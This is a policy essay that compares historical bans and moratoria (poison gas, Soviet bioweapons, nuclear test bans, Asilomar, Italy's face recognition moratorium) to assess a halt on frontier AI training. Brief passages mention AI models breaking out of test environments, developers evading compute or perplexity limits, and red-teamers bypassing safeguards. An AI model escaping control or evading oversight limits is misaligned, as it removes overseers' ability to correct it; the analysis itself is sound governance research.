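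The idea comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist. A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on compute. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the operations, they escape the compute limit but still reach the same perplexity. Developers also track prediction errors throughout pre-training, so they could stop a run as it approached the threshold. With most other tests of ability, they would learn the result only after much or all of the training was done.

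But the score covers only part of what makes a model capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes it as essentially a measure of pre-training, though he considers it a good candidate for one measure among several. A developer could stop just short of the limit and then use post-training to make the model much better at hacking. That is presumably one reason OpenAI wants other tests as well.

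Microsoft's AI chief also says that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, and Pachocki acknowledges the problem. Laboratories test their models on different texts and divide the text into tokens differently. Since a drop of only about 0.2 separates GPT-3.5 from much stronger models, even a small difference in method could decide whether a model is over the limit. A regulator could partly solve this problem by testing every model on the same secret texts and calculating the score per character.

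Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that he also did not specify the safety milestone developers would have to reach or who would verify it. At present, only a developer's own staff and any evaluators with access to its training records could tell that the developer had crossed a threshold. A company could hide this by reporting the score of an earlier version of the model.

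Like any fixed ceiling, this one would constrain the leader most and have little effect on a developer far below the first limit. OpenAI says that its pause in September had a "real competitive cost", and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. By publishing its perplexity scores, it has also given those rivals a clearer idea of how far ahead it is.

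## What happened when other technologies were banned in use or in development?

For much of the twentieth century, international law banned armies from using poison gas but let them develop, make and store it. Later treaties on chemical and biological weapons also banned their development, which makes these weapons the closest comparison with AI.

| Treaty | Use | Development and production | Inspections |
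|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Forbidden in war between parties | Allowed | None |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Left to the 1925 Protocol | Forbidden | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Forbidden | Forbidden | By an international body |

### Poison gas

Gas killed nearly 100,000 people in the First World War, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. In 1920 Britain asked military advisers at the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, about gas weapons. They replied that limits on peacetime production would not prevent use in war and that banning laboratory research was out of the question (Zanders, 2025, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*). A French delegate, René Viviani, thought that preventing the use of gas would require preventing its manufacture, and that this would be even harder than preventing the manufacture of guns. Many of the chemicals also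 had commercial uses. Lord Robert Cecil, one of the League's founders, wanted scientists to publish all their research on war gases so that no country could hope to surprise another.

The Geneva Protocol of June 1925 banned only use. Its parties agreed to be bound "as between themselves", so the ban did not protect countries that had not joined. It also lapsed if the enemy used gas first, and many governments said so when they ratified it. NTI, a nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction, points out that the Protocol has no verification provisions because it is a rule of warfare and not an arms control agreement. Even without such provisions, soldiers with chemical burns were strong evidence of a violation.

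Compliance was uneven. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s, although all four countries were parties to the Protocol. The UN Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons against Iran but imposed no sanctions on Iraq for it. In the Second World War, neither side used gas on the battlefields of Europe, and fear of retaliation probably mattered at least as much as the law. The Protocol left stockpiles legal, so each side could threaten to retaliate with gas. That threat helped enforce the ban on use, and a ban on development would have removed the weapons that made it possible.

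Meanwhile, chemical weapons became deadlier. In 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a German chemist looking for insecticides, discovered tabun, the first nerve agent. Germany later made about 12,000 tonnes of it. The Treaty of Versailles had forbidden Germany to manufacture poison gas, but Hitler had repudiated its military clauses in 1935, and the Geneva Protocol did not forbid production. By the 1970s and 1980s, about 25 states were developing chemical weapons, according to UNODA.

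The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, forbids members to develop, produce, store or use these weapons "under any circumstances", so members may no longer use them even to retaliate against a chemical attack. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit weapons sites and civilian chemical plants. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes how companies pressed for limits on these inspections to protect their trade secrets. A member can also demand a search of almost any site in another member's territory, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

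Eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and in July 2023 the OPCW certified that they had destroyed all of it, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium. The certification covers only what governments declared. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. Water companies and manufacturers need chlorine, so the convention bans its use as a weapon rather than the chemical itself. Similarly, San Francisco bars its departments from using facial recognition but lets them own cameras.

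Like AI, the chemicals used to make poison gas have both peaceful and harmful uses. Diplomats chose to ban the use of gas in 1925 partly because an attack was much easier to detect than the purpose of a factory's chemicals. With AI, use is often harder to detect than development, since a forbidden facial recognition search is harder to notice than a frontier training run.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

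In 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for any other country to do the same. His government considered them unreliable in battle and already had nuclear weapons, so it lost little by giving up biological ones. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It forbids members to develop, produce or store biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. It does not mention research and has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

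The Soviet government signed the convention and then enlarged its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, prepared anthrax, smallpox and plague for use as weapons, and genetically engineered bacteria to resist antibiotics.

Outsiders got their first strong evidence of the Soviet programme in April 1979, when anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation. He did so in 1992, 17 years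 after the convention took effect.

The lack of inspections also made it harder to reassure anyone. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and assumed the Americans had merely hidden their programme better. Inspectors might have corrected that belief, though Soviet leaders could have continued their own programme anyway. Finke reports that the United States still accuses Russia and North Korea of violating the convention, and that Russia accuses the United States of the same.

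The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act on an opponent's violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The Soviet case partly supports this. The United States raised the Sverdlovsk outbreak publicly in 1980 but stayed in the convention. It is less clear what a stronger response would have achieved, since the government did not want to resume making biological weapons.

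A ban on biological weapons is most like the parts of an AI moratorium that cover research and small training runs, because a laboratory for dangerous bacteria can look like a vaccine laboratory. Biopreparat's secrecy, despite its size, is also a reason to doubt that a large AI project would quickly become public just because many people knew about it.

### Nuclear tests above and below ground

From November 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union observed an informal moratorium on nuclear tests, with no treaty and no agreed inspections. It is one of the few cases in which rivals paused the development of a technology they considered decisive. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and did so two days later. It exploded more than 50 devices in about two months, including the most powerful bomb ever tested. It had evidently prepared these tests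 during the moratorium.

The breakout was easy to detect, and the United States carried out an underground test within two weeks. But the American test organisation had run down, so a full response took almost eight months, with a new series of atmospheric tests beginning in April 1962. Laboratories that halted AI training might face a similar delay if they had dispersed their staff or put their chips to other uses.

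The three governments had also been negotiating a permanent ban. They could detect explosions in the air from their radioactive dust, which is how the Americans discovered the first Soviet test in 1949. A small underground explosion was harder to identify, because on a seismograph it could look like an earthquake. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union, which regarded inspections as a cover for spying, would accept no more than three.

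The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled on a ban that needed no on-site inspections. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crosses the testing country's borders. A week after the treaty took effect in October, the United States launched its first Vela satellites, built to detect nuclear explosions in space.

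The three governments largely kept the treaty, although some underground tests leaked debris across borders. France and China refused to sign, and France continued to test in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Radioactive fallout nevertheless dropped sharply. The treaty did much less to limit weapons development. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out more than a thousand further tests underground and used them to develop new warheads. Governments did not complete a treaty against all nuclear tests until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

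A limit on the largest AI training runs would likewise forbid what outsiders can most easily see. Developers might respond as the weapons laboratories did and move to permitted methods, such as post-training. Unlike a nuclear test, though, each new frontier model can earn its developer billions of dollars from customers. The test ban could also reduce fallout while weapons research continued, because the fallout came from the explosions. If the danger of AI comes from a model's capabilities, a limit on training runs would not prevent it once developers reached those capabilities by another route.

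### Inspections that reveal too much

The Soviet fear of spies fits a general explanation for why governments so seldom limit their weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that countries refuse inspections because inspectors would learn more than whether the country is complying. A visit to confirm that a base holds no forbidden missiles can also reveal how best to attack the base. In most other theories, the obstacle is the fear of secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman point out that a country could dispel this fear by allowing inspections.

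In their model, one country may arm secretly and another may respond with sanctions, weapons of its own or war. An agreement with inspections is possible only if:

least openness that deters cheating ≤ greatest openness that is safe

Deterring cheating takes more inspection when a country can arm quickly, when the new weapon would change the balance of power a lot, or when it resembles civilian equipment. A country can safely allow less inspection when it keeps other secrets in the same places. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors must visit 30 bases to deter cheating, but that seeing more than 20 would let their government plan a successful surprise attack. No agreement can then satisfy both countries. If a sensor reduced the number of visits needed to 15, an agreement could satisfy both.

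If inspections revealed nothing except violations, the two countries could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect inspectors would report cheating at once, so the other country would be no worse off than without an agreement, and until then both would save the cost of an arms race. Coe and Vaynman assume that inspections cost almost nothing, but in Gan's model of an AI pause, the cost of monitoring eventually ends cooperation. Coe and Vaynman also leave out domestic politics, which they think is mostly a consequence of the same problem.

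Their clearest example is Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and it was also trying to overthrow him. The office responsible for hiding his weapons programmes also organised his personal security, so inspectors who investigated the weapons would also learn about his security. The CIA had already infiltrated inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits to Saddam's palaces and security offices, and American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons. The United States invaded in 2003, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

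Governments could agree to limit weapons that they could monitor well enough from outside. In the 1920s and early 1930s, the naval powers limited battleships without inspectors, because the ships took years to build in yards that spies and journalists could watch. They failed to limit aircraft, because a factory that made passenger planes could quickly switch to bombers. Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because inspectors would have seen how weak they were.

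Better inspection methods can also make an agreement possible. In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. At a missile factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was a forbidden type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Scher and Thiergart describe a digital equivalent, in which a protected part of an AI chip runs only code that both governments have approved, so a model could be tested without revealing its secrets. They doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a hostile government.

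Vaynman and Volpe apply this reasoning to 24 military technologies. They ask how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Nuclear facilities are hard to classify from outside, but they are isolated from most other military activities, so governments can admit inspectors without exposing much else. Arms control has the worst prospects when a technology is both hard to classify and widely used. The only agreement they found covering such a technology was the Biological Weapons Convention, which they consider flawed because of its verification problems.

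A technology can also move into this group. In 1967, governments banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for satellite inspections, because intelligence agencies could still tell military satellites from scientific ones. By the late 1970s, spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also disable it, and armed forces and businesses depended on satellites for many purposes. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

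Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to belong to the same group and call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable". They suggest that governments restrict behaviour instead of capabilities, although this means responding only after the damage is done. Their forecast concerns military AI, which inspectors would have to distinguish from civilian AI by examining the software. A halt on all frontier training runs, civilian or military, would not require that distinction. Inspectors would still have to enter data centres that hold commercial and military secrets, so the conflict between transparency and security would remain.

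### Scientists who paused their own work

In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The first kind would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would have put DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria. The scientists feared that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people.

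The request had no legal force, and nobody inspected laboratories, but no violation came to light. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most experiments could resume with precautions that matched the risk, while the most dangerous should wait. The precautions included using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into rules for the researchers it funded.

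The pause ended after seven months because the scientists could specify safeguards that biologists could build and test. AI developers have no equivalent of the weakened bacterium. Their models have broken out of test environments, and nobody can reliably make a capable model harmless once it escapes.

The biologists also had little to sell in 1974, and some became less patient once that changed. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They later said they had destroyed the results. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that a meeting like Asilomar would be harder to repeat, because most of the scientists in the 1970s had worked at public institutions and many now worked for companies. Most frontier AI researchers also work for companies.

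Asilomar's organisers left military work, including biological weapons, off the agenda, and the Soviet weapons programme was starting to use genetic engineering at about the same time. A pause agreed among scientists depends on their caring what their colleagues think and on their governments letting them stop.

In October 2014, the US government used funding instead of persuasion to restrict gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Three years earlier, two research teams had modified H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, and accidents at federal laboratories in 2014 increased concern about such work. The government stopped new funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air among mammals. It asked researchers who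 already had such funding to stop voluntarily.

The pause did not cover studies of naturally occurring strains unless the experiments could reasonably be expected to make them more dangerous. Agencies could also exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The pause stopped 21 projects, and the NIH later let ten of them resume. In December 2017, the government replaced the pause with a review of each risky proposal before funding. Neither policy covered privately funded research or other governments' laboratories.

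Whether the pause applied depended largely on what a scientist could "reasonably" expect. In 2016 the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance proposed work with the Wuhan Institute of Virology that would combine parts of different bat coronaviruses. The NIH decided that the pause did not apply, on condition that the researchers stop if a hybrid virus grew more than ten times as well as the original strain. They would learn how well a hybrid grew only after making it. Capability thresholds for AI can have the same problem.

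American agencies paid for much of the virus research they wanted to stop, so they could withhold grants without needing a new law. Withholding public grants would hardly affect a frontier AI laboratory that raises tens of billions of dollars from investors. It could have more effect on university research into new training methods, although companies might hire the researchers.

### The edited twins

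Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that descendants can inherit. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit in Washington called it irresponsible to use the technique to attempt a pregnancy until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed on the purpose. They supported laboratory research, so the norm worked like a use moratorium. Scientists could improve the technique and edit embryos as long as nobody tried to start a pregnancy.

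In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the CCR5 gene to protect them from HIV, but the edits did not reproduce the natural mutation known to give that protection. *MIT Technology Review* had just revealed his project after finding records of it in a Chinese register of clinical trials. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had advised him against them, but none had made them public.

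Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited pregnancies with gene-edited embryos but specified no serious punishment. In December 2019, a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies in 2020 and counted 75 countries that prohibited heritable editing and none that expressly permitted it.

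The norm survived this breach, partly because He Jiankui gained nothing that rivals had to match. Other countries did not need edited children to defend themselves, and his reputation suffered badly. But a secret training run that produced a much stronger model would give competitors a reason to abandon their own restraint.

In other ways the case more closely resembles that of openly published AI models. A small team could edit the embryos because laboratory research was legal and the tools were cheap, just as one person can fine-tune a published model for a forbidden purpose. The authorities acted after the births and could not reverse the edits.

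### Commercial value and the number of parties

The Chemical Weapons Convention let the chemical industry keep almost all of its business. The industry's main American trade association supported ratification, partly because the convention restricts trade with countries that stay outside it. A halt on frontier AI would take away the next product of some of the world's most valuable companies. Gain-of-function research and nuclear tests had scientific or military value, but no company's future sales depended on them as heavily.

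A halt to frontier AI development looks easier to start than the chemical weapons ban because fewer parties would have to agree at first. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed almost every country to join, while three governments could end most atmospheric nuclear tests. An AI halt would be closer to the test ban, since most frontier developers are in the United States and China. But a single developer outside an AI agreement could make it fail, whereas France and China could not undo the test ban's benefits by continuing to test, because their tests produced only a fraction of the earlier fallout.

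Coe and Vaynman mention that banning a technology's civilian uses along with its military ones can also make an agreement easier to verify. Between the wars, for example, the great powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles. Inspectors would not have had to guess which lorries might carry soldiers, and spies could have noticed a working vehicle factory. The economic loss would have been enormous, and Coe and Vaynman say their model does not cover such bargains.

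A halt on all frontier training would be such a bargain, but people would immediately lose less. A ban on making vehicles would have left fewer on the roads each year as old ones wore out. AI models do not wear out, so people would give up only future improvements.

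## Which lessons of use bans carry over to a halt on development?

A lesson from a use ban applies to a halt on development only if the same causes are present in development. Austin's police got around their ban because they still wanted face matches, a neighbouring force could lawfully run the searches, and emailing a photograph was easy. To predict whether AI developers would get around a halt in the same way, one has to check whether each of these conditions holds for training runs.

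The American bans offer several lessons to test this way. Italy's moratorium on face recognition in public places offers more, because it has already passed two deadlines.

### Italy's moratorium, 2021 to 2026

In December 2021, Italy's parliament suspended the installation and use of video surveillance with face recognition in public places and places open to the public. The suspension was to last until parliament passed a law on the subject or until the end of 2023, whichever came first. Parliament had not passed one by 2023, so it moved the deadline to the end of 2025.

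The rule mainly binds private owners. A cinema or supermarket, for example, may not install such cameras, according to Rete Diritti Umani Digitali (2026), a coalition of Italian civil society groups. Police may use them against crime if Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, approves. Judicial authorities don't need its approval.

Public bodies came close to breaking the moratorium, and may have broken it. In May 2024, the news agency Ansa reported that Rome was preparing to install face recognition in its metro stations. The plan conflicted with the moratorium, according to L'Indipendente's *Roma* (2024), and the Garante asked the city to explain.

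A larger system was already running at Rome's Olympic Stadium. Rijtano (2026), in *Privacy watchdog halted facial recognition at Rome's Olympic Stadium*, reports that cameras at the entrances took seven photographs of each spectator whenever the system was on. The system kept the photographs for seven days with the person's name, date of birth and seat number. After a crime, an operator could search them for a suspect's face.

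The stadium's operator bought the system in 2021, and Rijtano's outlet, IrpiMedia, revealed it in 2023. The Garante first inspected it in August 2024. In March 2025 the interior minister told the Senate that the system complied with privacy rules. Ten weeks later the Garante demanded that the ministry suspend it because it had no adequate legal basis, and the ministry did so the next day.

The moratorium then reached its second deadline. Each year the government issues a decree that extends dozens of expiring measures, but lawmakers added the moratorium only after the decree had gone to parliament, according to a dossier of the Senato, the upper house. Parliament held the final vote on 25 February 2026, and the law appeared in the official gazette three days later (Finanza e Fisco, *D.L. n. 200/2025. Il Decreto Milleproroghe è stato convertito in legge*, 2026). The extension to the end of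 2027 therefore became law about two months after the old deadline had passed.

Seven months later, on 30 September 2026, Legislative Decree 160 took effect and gave the police their own rules, according to Mondaq's *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026). Police may now identify people in real time in public places to prevent specific threats and to find missing people or victims of kidnapping and trafficking. The draft that ministers approved in August required a prosecutor's authorisation, which could last 15 days and be extended for 15 more, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition*. Police can also search for fugitives and people suspected of serious crimes, but a judge must normally approve the search, which is limited to a week unless extended, according to TecnoAndroid's *Riconoscimento facciale AI, la polizia lo usa dal 30 settembre* (2026).

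It is debatable whether the moratorium has ended. Parliament wanted it to last until a comprehensive law was in place, and the decree's rules on face recognition are about police work, so cinemas and supermarkets are probably still bound until the end of 2027. The police were the first to receive new powers, and the moratorium had restricted them least.

### Exceptions that become the main route

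Exceptions tend to grow when the people who benefit from them also decide when they apply, and when the equipment is already in place. New Orleans let its police send some face searches to a state office, and officers were soon getting live alerts from a private camera network.

The Olympic Stadium may be another example. In 2016 the Garante approved a system to compare faces after a clash between fans. A source told Rijtano that the 2021 version might have converted every spectator's face into a biometric template at the entrance. The inspection reports don't make clear whether it did. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights has warned of "how quickly measures framed as exceptional can start to feel routine", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*.

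L'Eco Vicentino's *Il Governo accelera sul riconoscimento facciale con l'IA* reports that some Italian lawyers expect the same of the new decree. According to Domani's *L'Ai entra nelle indagini* (2026), the former magistrate Nello Rossi considers the list of permitted uses strict and worries more about the Interior Ministry's wide freedom to add rules by its own decree.

The lesson about exceptions in use bans also applies to a halt on development. Draft proposals for a halt make exceptions for specialised AI or for research at approved sites, and Anthropic's 14-day waiting period exempts safety work. A laboratory would usually be the first to judge whether its own project qualified, and it would have the chips and staff to proceed even if the project didn't.

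A defender of exceptions could reply that training is easier to ration than policing, because computation can be measured in chip-hours, while a "specific threat" has no unit of measurement. Suppose a treaty let a data centre with 10,000 chips spend 1 percent of its time on safety research. Over 100 days that would be 240,000 chip-hours, about a third of what a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs. The ration would keep a developer from hiding a frontier run inside the exception. It would do little to limit small experiments, which can produce important innovations on a few chips.

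### Work that moves elsewhere

Banned work moves elsewhere when someone outside the ban's reach can do it and easily send back the result. Both conditions hold for AI development. A company in a country that had halted training could rent a stronger model from a country that hadn't, and receive its answers over the internet as easily as a facial recognition match.

Moving AI development to another country is much slower. Leander's police already had the software when Austin's officers wrote to them, whereas a country that wanted to attract frontier training would need a data centre. Finke cites an estimate that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and that the fastest plan for a gigawatt site allows 12 months. Countries in the agreement could also refuse to sell chips to that country.

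The lesson therefore carries over, but less strongly for now. It will apply more fully as training requires fewer chips, because more places will already have enough. Developers could also switch to a permitted method without moving abroad, for example by turning to post-training once they reach a compute limit.

### Violations that come to light by chance

The people who know about a violation often have no reason to report it. That was true in Austin and New Orleans, and it would be true in a laboratory that broke a waiting period or ran banned experiments. It is less true of a frontier training run, because the run depends on many outside suppliers.

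Italy's experience suggests that appointing an outside monitor, the usual remedy, is not enough on its own. The Garante had the power to inspect but took three years to visit the stadium, and the last of those years came after journalists had published the story. The Interior Ministry will not disclose how often the system identified anyone. Rete Diritti Umani Digitali says the authorities have repeatedly invoked state secrecy in response to its requests for information about police face recognition. A monitor needs scheduled inspections and a right to the records, or it will depend on the same chance disclosures as everyone else.

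With those additions the lesson carries over, but the remedy is harder to apply to development. An auditor can read San Francisco's search logs without learning military secrets, but an inspector in a Chinese or American data centre might learn some, which is the obstacle that Coe and Vaynman describe.

### Reversal after a shock

New Orleans loosened its ban during a surge in violent crime. After riots in Milan, Italian Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni named biometric recognition as one way to identify people who hide under a hood, according to MOW's *Chi è che fornisce i sistemi di sorveglianza e chi ci guadagna*. Her government had already approved the measure by then, so the riots gave it a new justification rather than causing it.

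A shock can make a forbidden tool look more valuable. During a halt on development, stronger models could come to look more valuable if a war began, a rival announced a breakthrough, or a new disease appeared that scientists thought such a model could help cure. Fear of China already has this effect in American debate.

Shocks can also strengthen a rule. The killing of George Floyd led three large companies to stop selling face recognition to the police, and the attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause some of its training. So a shock will probably change support for a halt, raising it if people blame AI and lowering it if they think AI would have helped.

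A halt on development is in one respect more resistant to panic than a use ban. A police force can switch on face recognition the day after a vote to lift a ban, but a government that lifted a halt would wait months for a new model. By then the emergency might have passed or the public might have changed its mind. That protection disappears if developers have kept a partly trained model.

### Going first

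Use bans spread quickly at first. San Francisco adopted its ban in May 2019, Somerville followed in June, Oakland in July and Berkeley in October. Each later council could copy an earlier ordinance and could see that nothing terrible had happened in the cities that had already acted. Adopting a ban did not weaken any of these cities relative to its neighbours.

A country that halts development first becomes weaker relative to countries that continue. Its example is also less informative than that of a country that bans a use. A rival that watched for a year would learn that a halt is possible, but it would also gain a year's advantage, which is a reason to keep watching rather than join. The lesson about going first therefore doesn't carry over to the halt itself.

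Nuclear testing provides a partial objection. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, though the United States and Britain had not agreed to stop. They kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in September, but all three stopped that November. The Soviet announcement may have increased the pressure on the other two, although it came just after the Soviet Union had completed a series of tests, when it had the least to lose by stopping. A leading AI developer could likewise pause soon after finishing a model and invite others to join the pause before its lead disappeared.

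Going first makes more sense for the parts of a halt that require little sacrifice. One country could write a workable definition of a training run, test a method for counting chips or set up a channel for whistleblowers, and another could adopt the result without either country stopping development.

### A line around a named act

A rule is easier to follow when people can tell beforehand whether an act would break it. The terms "obtain" and "use" are fairly clear in this respect, although the New Orleans police later argued that sending someone a photograph was not a use. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is clearer still. A ban on superintelligence lacks this clarity, because a developer may not know what a model can do until it exists.

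The lesson carries over, but a clear line also shows people exactly how far they can go. The first version of Italy's decree let police convert the faces of everyone at a match or a demonstration into biometric data and keep the data for a week. The Garante objected that this broke the AI Act. Fanpage.it's *Riconoscimento facciale per la Polizia, ok dal cdm alle nuove regole sull'IA* reports that under the revised version, cameras can still record every face and the recordings can be kept for a week, but the software may analyse them only after a crime. The crowd is in much the same position as before, except that police convert the faces later.

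A clear limit on development also becomes less accurate over time, because better methods let developers do more with the same compute. Finke still prefers such limits. He thinks governments might one day restrict dangerous capabilities directly, such as a model's ability to copy itself without help, and would not then need to keep adjusting the rule. But nobody has yet defined a level of capability precisely enough to stop developers from getting around it.

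### How a moratorium ends

Italy made a new law the condition for ending its moratorium. Anyone can check whether a law exists, but its existence does not prove that face recognition has become accurate or that the police can be trusted with it. Bachelet's condition, proof that authorities respect privacy and don't discriminate, is closer to the purpose of a moratorium but harder to verify. Finke finds the same conflict between matching the purpose and being verifiable in almost every way of ending a halt on AI development.

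Past treaties offer little guidance on when a halt on development should end. Finke examined agreements on nuclear arms, warships, missile defence, biological weapons, climate and the ozone layer, and none has criteria for when its purpose is fulfilled and it should end altogether. Most of their provisions on ending deal with a country leaving early. Several let a member withdraw after "extraordinary events", with three to 12 months' notice.

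Deadlines have precedents. In Italy, the moratorium's own deadlines led to two extensions and a short gap. The rules for police came when the government faced a different deadline, 10 October 2026, for using the powers parliament had given it to implement the EU's AI Act. What happens when a deadline is missed also depends on the default. California's three-year moratorium on face recognition in police body cameras lapsed at the start of 2023 because the legislature hadn't renewed it. Germany's government shut its oldest nuclear reactors for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and parliament turned the pause into a permanent phase-out that summer.

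A two-month gap like Italy's would matter much more in a training halt. A developer could lawfully start a hundred-day training run on the first day of the gap and be well over halfway through when the extension arrived. A fixed end date also lets companies prepare. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty at the end of 1936, and its engineers began designing the largest battleship ever built while the limits were still in force.

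Finke therefore combines a deadline with conditions to be written later. His proposed agreement among NATO members and China would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit on training compute. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

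The delay is sensible because no existing test is adequate. Finke describes one in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. He also considers waiting for a period without AI accidents, but that would be little evidence that stronger models are safe, and someone who wanted to prolong the halt could cause an accident on purpose.

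A pause under Finke's plan would be harder to extend than Italy's moratorium, which parliament could extend by a majority. Any one party could refuse both the conditions and the extension, and training would then resume. Finke suggests that a chosen group of the parties could decide instead, but those left out would have less reason to sign.

He would also let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre takes. If an outsider obtained enough chips to match the leaders and started building, the members could withdraw before it finished. He would drop the clause if no such outsider existed.

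### Growth stored up during a halt

A technology may improve while its use is banned. Italian police can buy better face recognition in 2026 than they could in 2021. But other police forces have been using the newer systems, so Italy can study those forces' wrongful arrests before its own police start using them. After a worldwide halt on training, nobody would have experience with the next model.

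That model could also be much stronger than the last, because chips and research can accumulate while nobody is allowed to use them for training. As a rough measure, the first unrestricted run could exceed the last one before the halt by this factor:

increase in effective compute = (growth in chips per year × growth in efficiency per year)^years

The table applies the formula to a two-year halt, using Gan's assumption that computing power doubles every six months (fourfold a year) and the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite. It also assumes that efficiency improves a tenth as fast if the halt restricts research, and that the number of chips stays the same if it restricts chips.

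| What the halt restricts besides training | Chips | Efficiency | Combined increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 times | 9 times | 144 times |
| Research | 16 times | 1.25 times | 20 times |
| Chips | 1 | 9 times | 9 times |
| Both | 1 | 1.25 times | 1.25 times |

Without a halt, developers would also have reached the 144-fold increase after two years, but they would have built several models along the way and could have learned from the faults of each. If they made the whole increase in a single run, safety researchers would have to prepare for a model that differed from anything they had tested. Fear of such a jump might also make governments reluctant to end the halt, and the longer they waited, the larger the jump would become.

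The usual reply is to end the halt gradually. Finke envisages raising the limit on compute in steps. In the worst case in the table, efficiency has risen ninefold, so a developer could match the last model before the halt with a ninth of the compute. A regulator would therefore first have to lower the limit to that level. If each further step quadrupled the compute, developers would need four steps to use everything they had stored up. With three months of testing after each step, this would take a year.

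The jump is less alarming for two other reasons. Companies would probably buy fewer chips during a halt, since they could use them only to run existing models. Safety research would also accumulate, and a two-year halt that produced a reliable way to detect deception in AI models could leave the world safer even with a 144-fold jump at the end.

A gradual return still requires every party to obey limits after the halt ends, when the party with the most unused chips has the most to gain by leaving the agreement. This is a strong argument for restricting chips from the start. Governments would then have fewer unused chips to release gradually, but they would have to accept the controls on chip factories that the hardwired pause requires.

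### Whether anything carries over

Someone could object that use bans offer no lessons for a halt on development, because the two can tolerate such different amounts of failure. A ban that cuts a city's face searches from a thousand a year to 13 has largely succeeded, but if a halt stopped all but 13 of a thousand dangerous training runs, those 13 could still cause all the harm it was meant to prevent. Enforcement that is good enough for the city could therefore be worthless for the halt.

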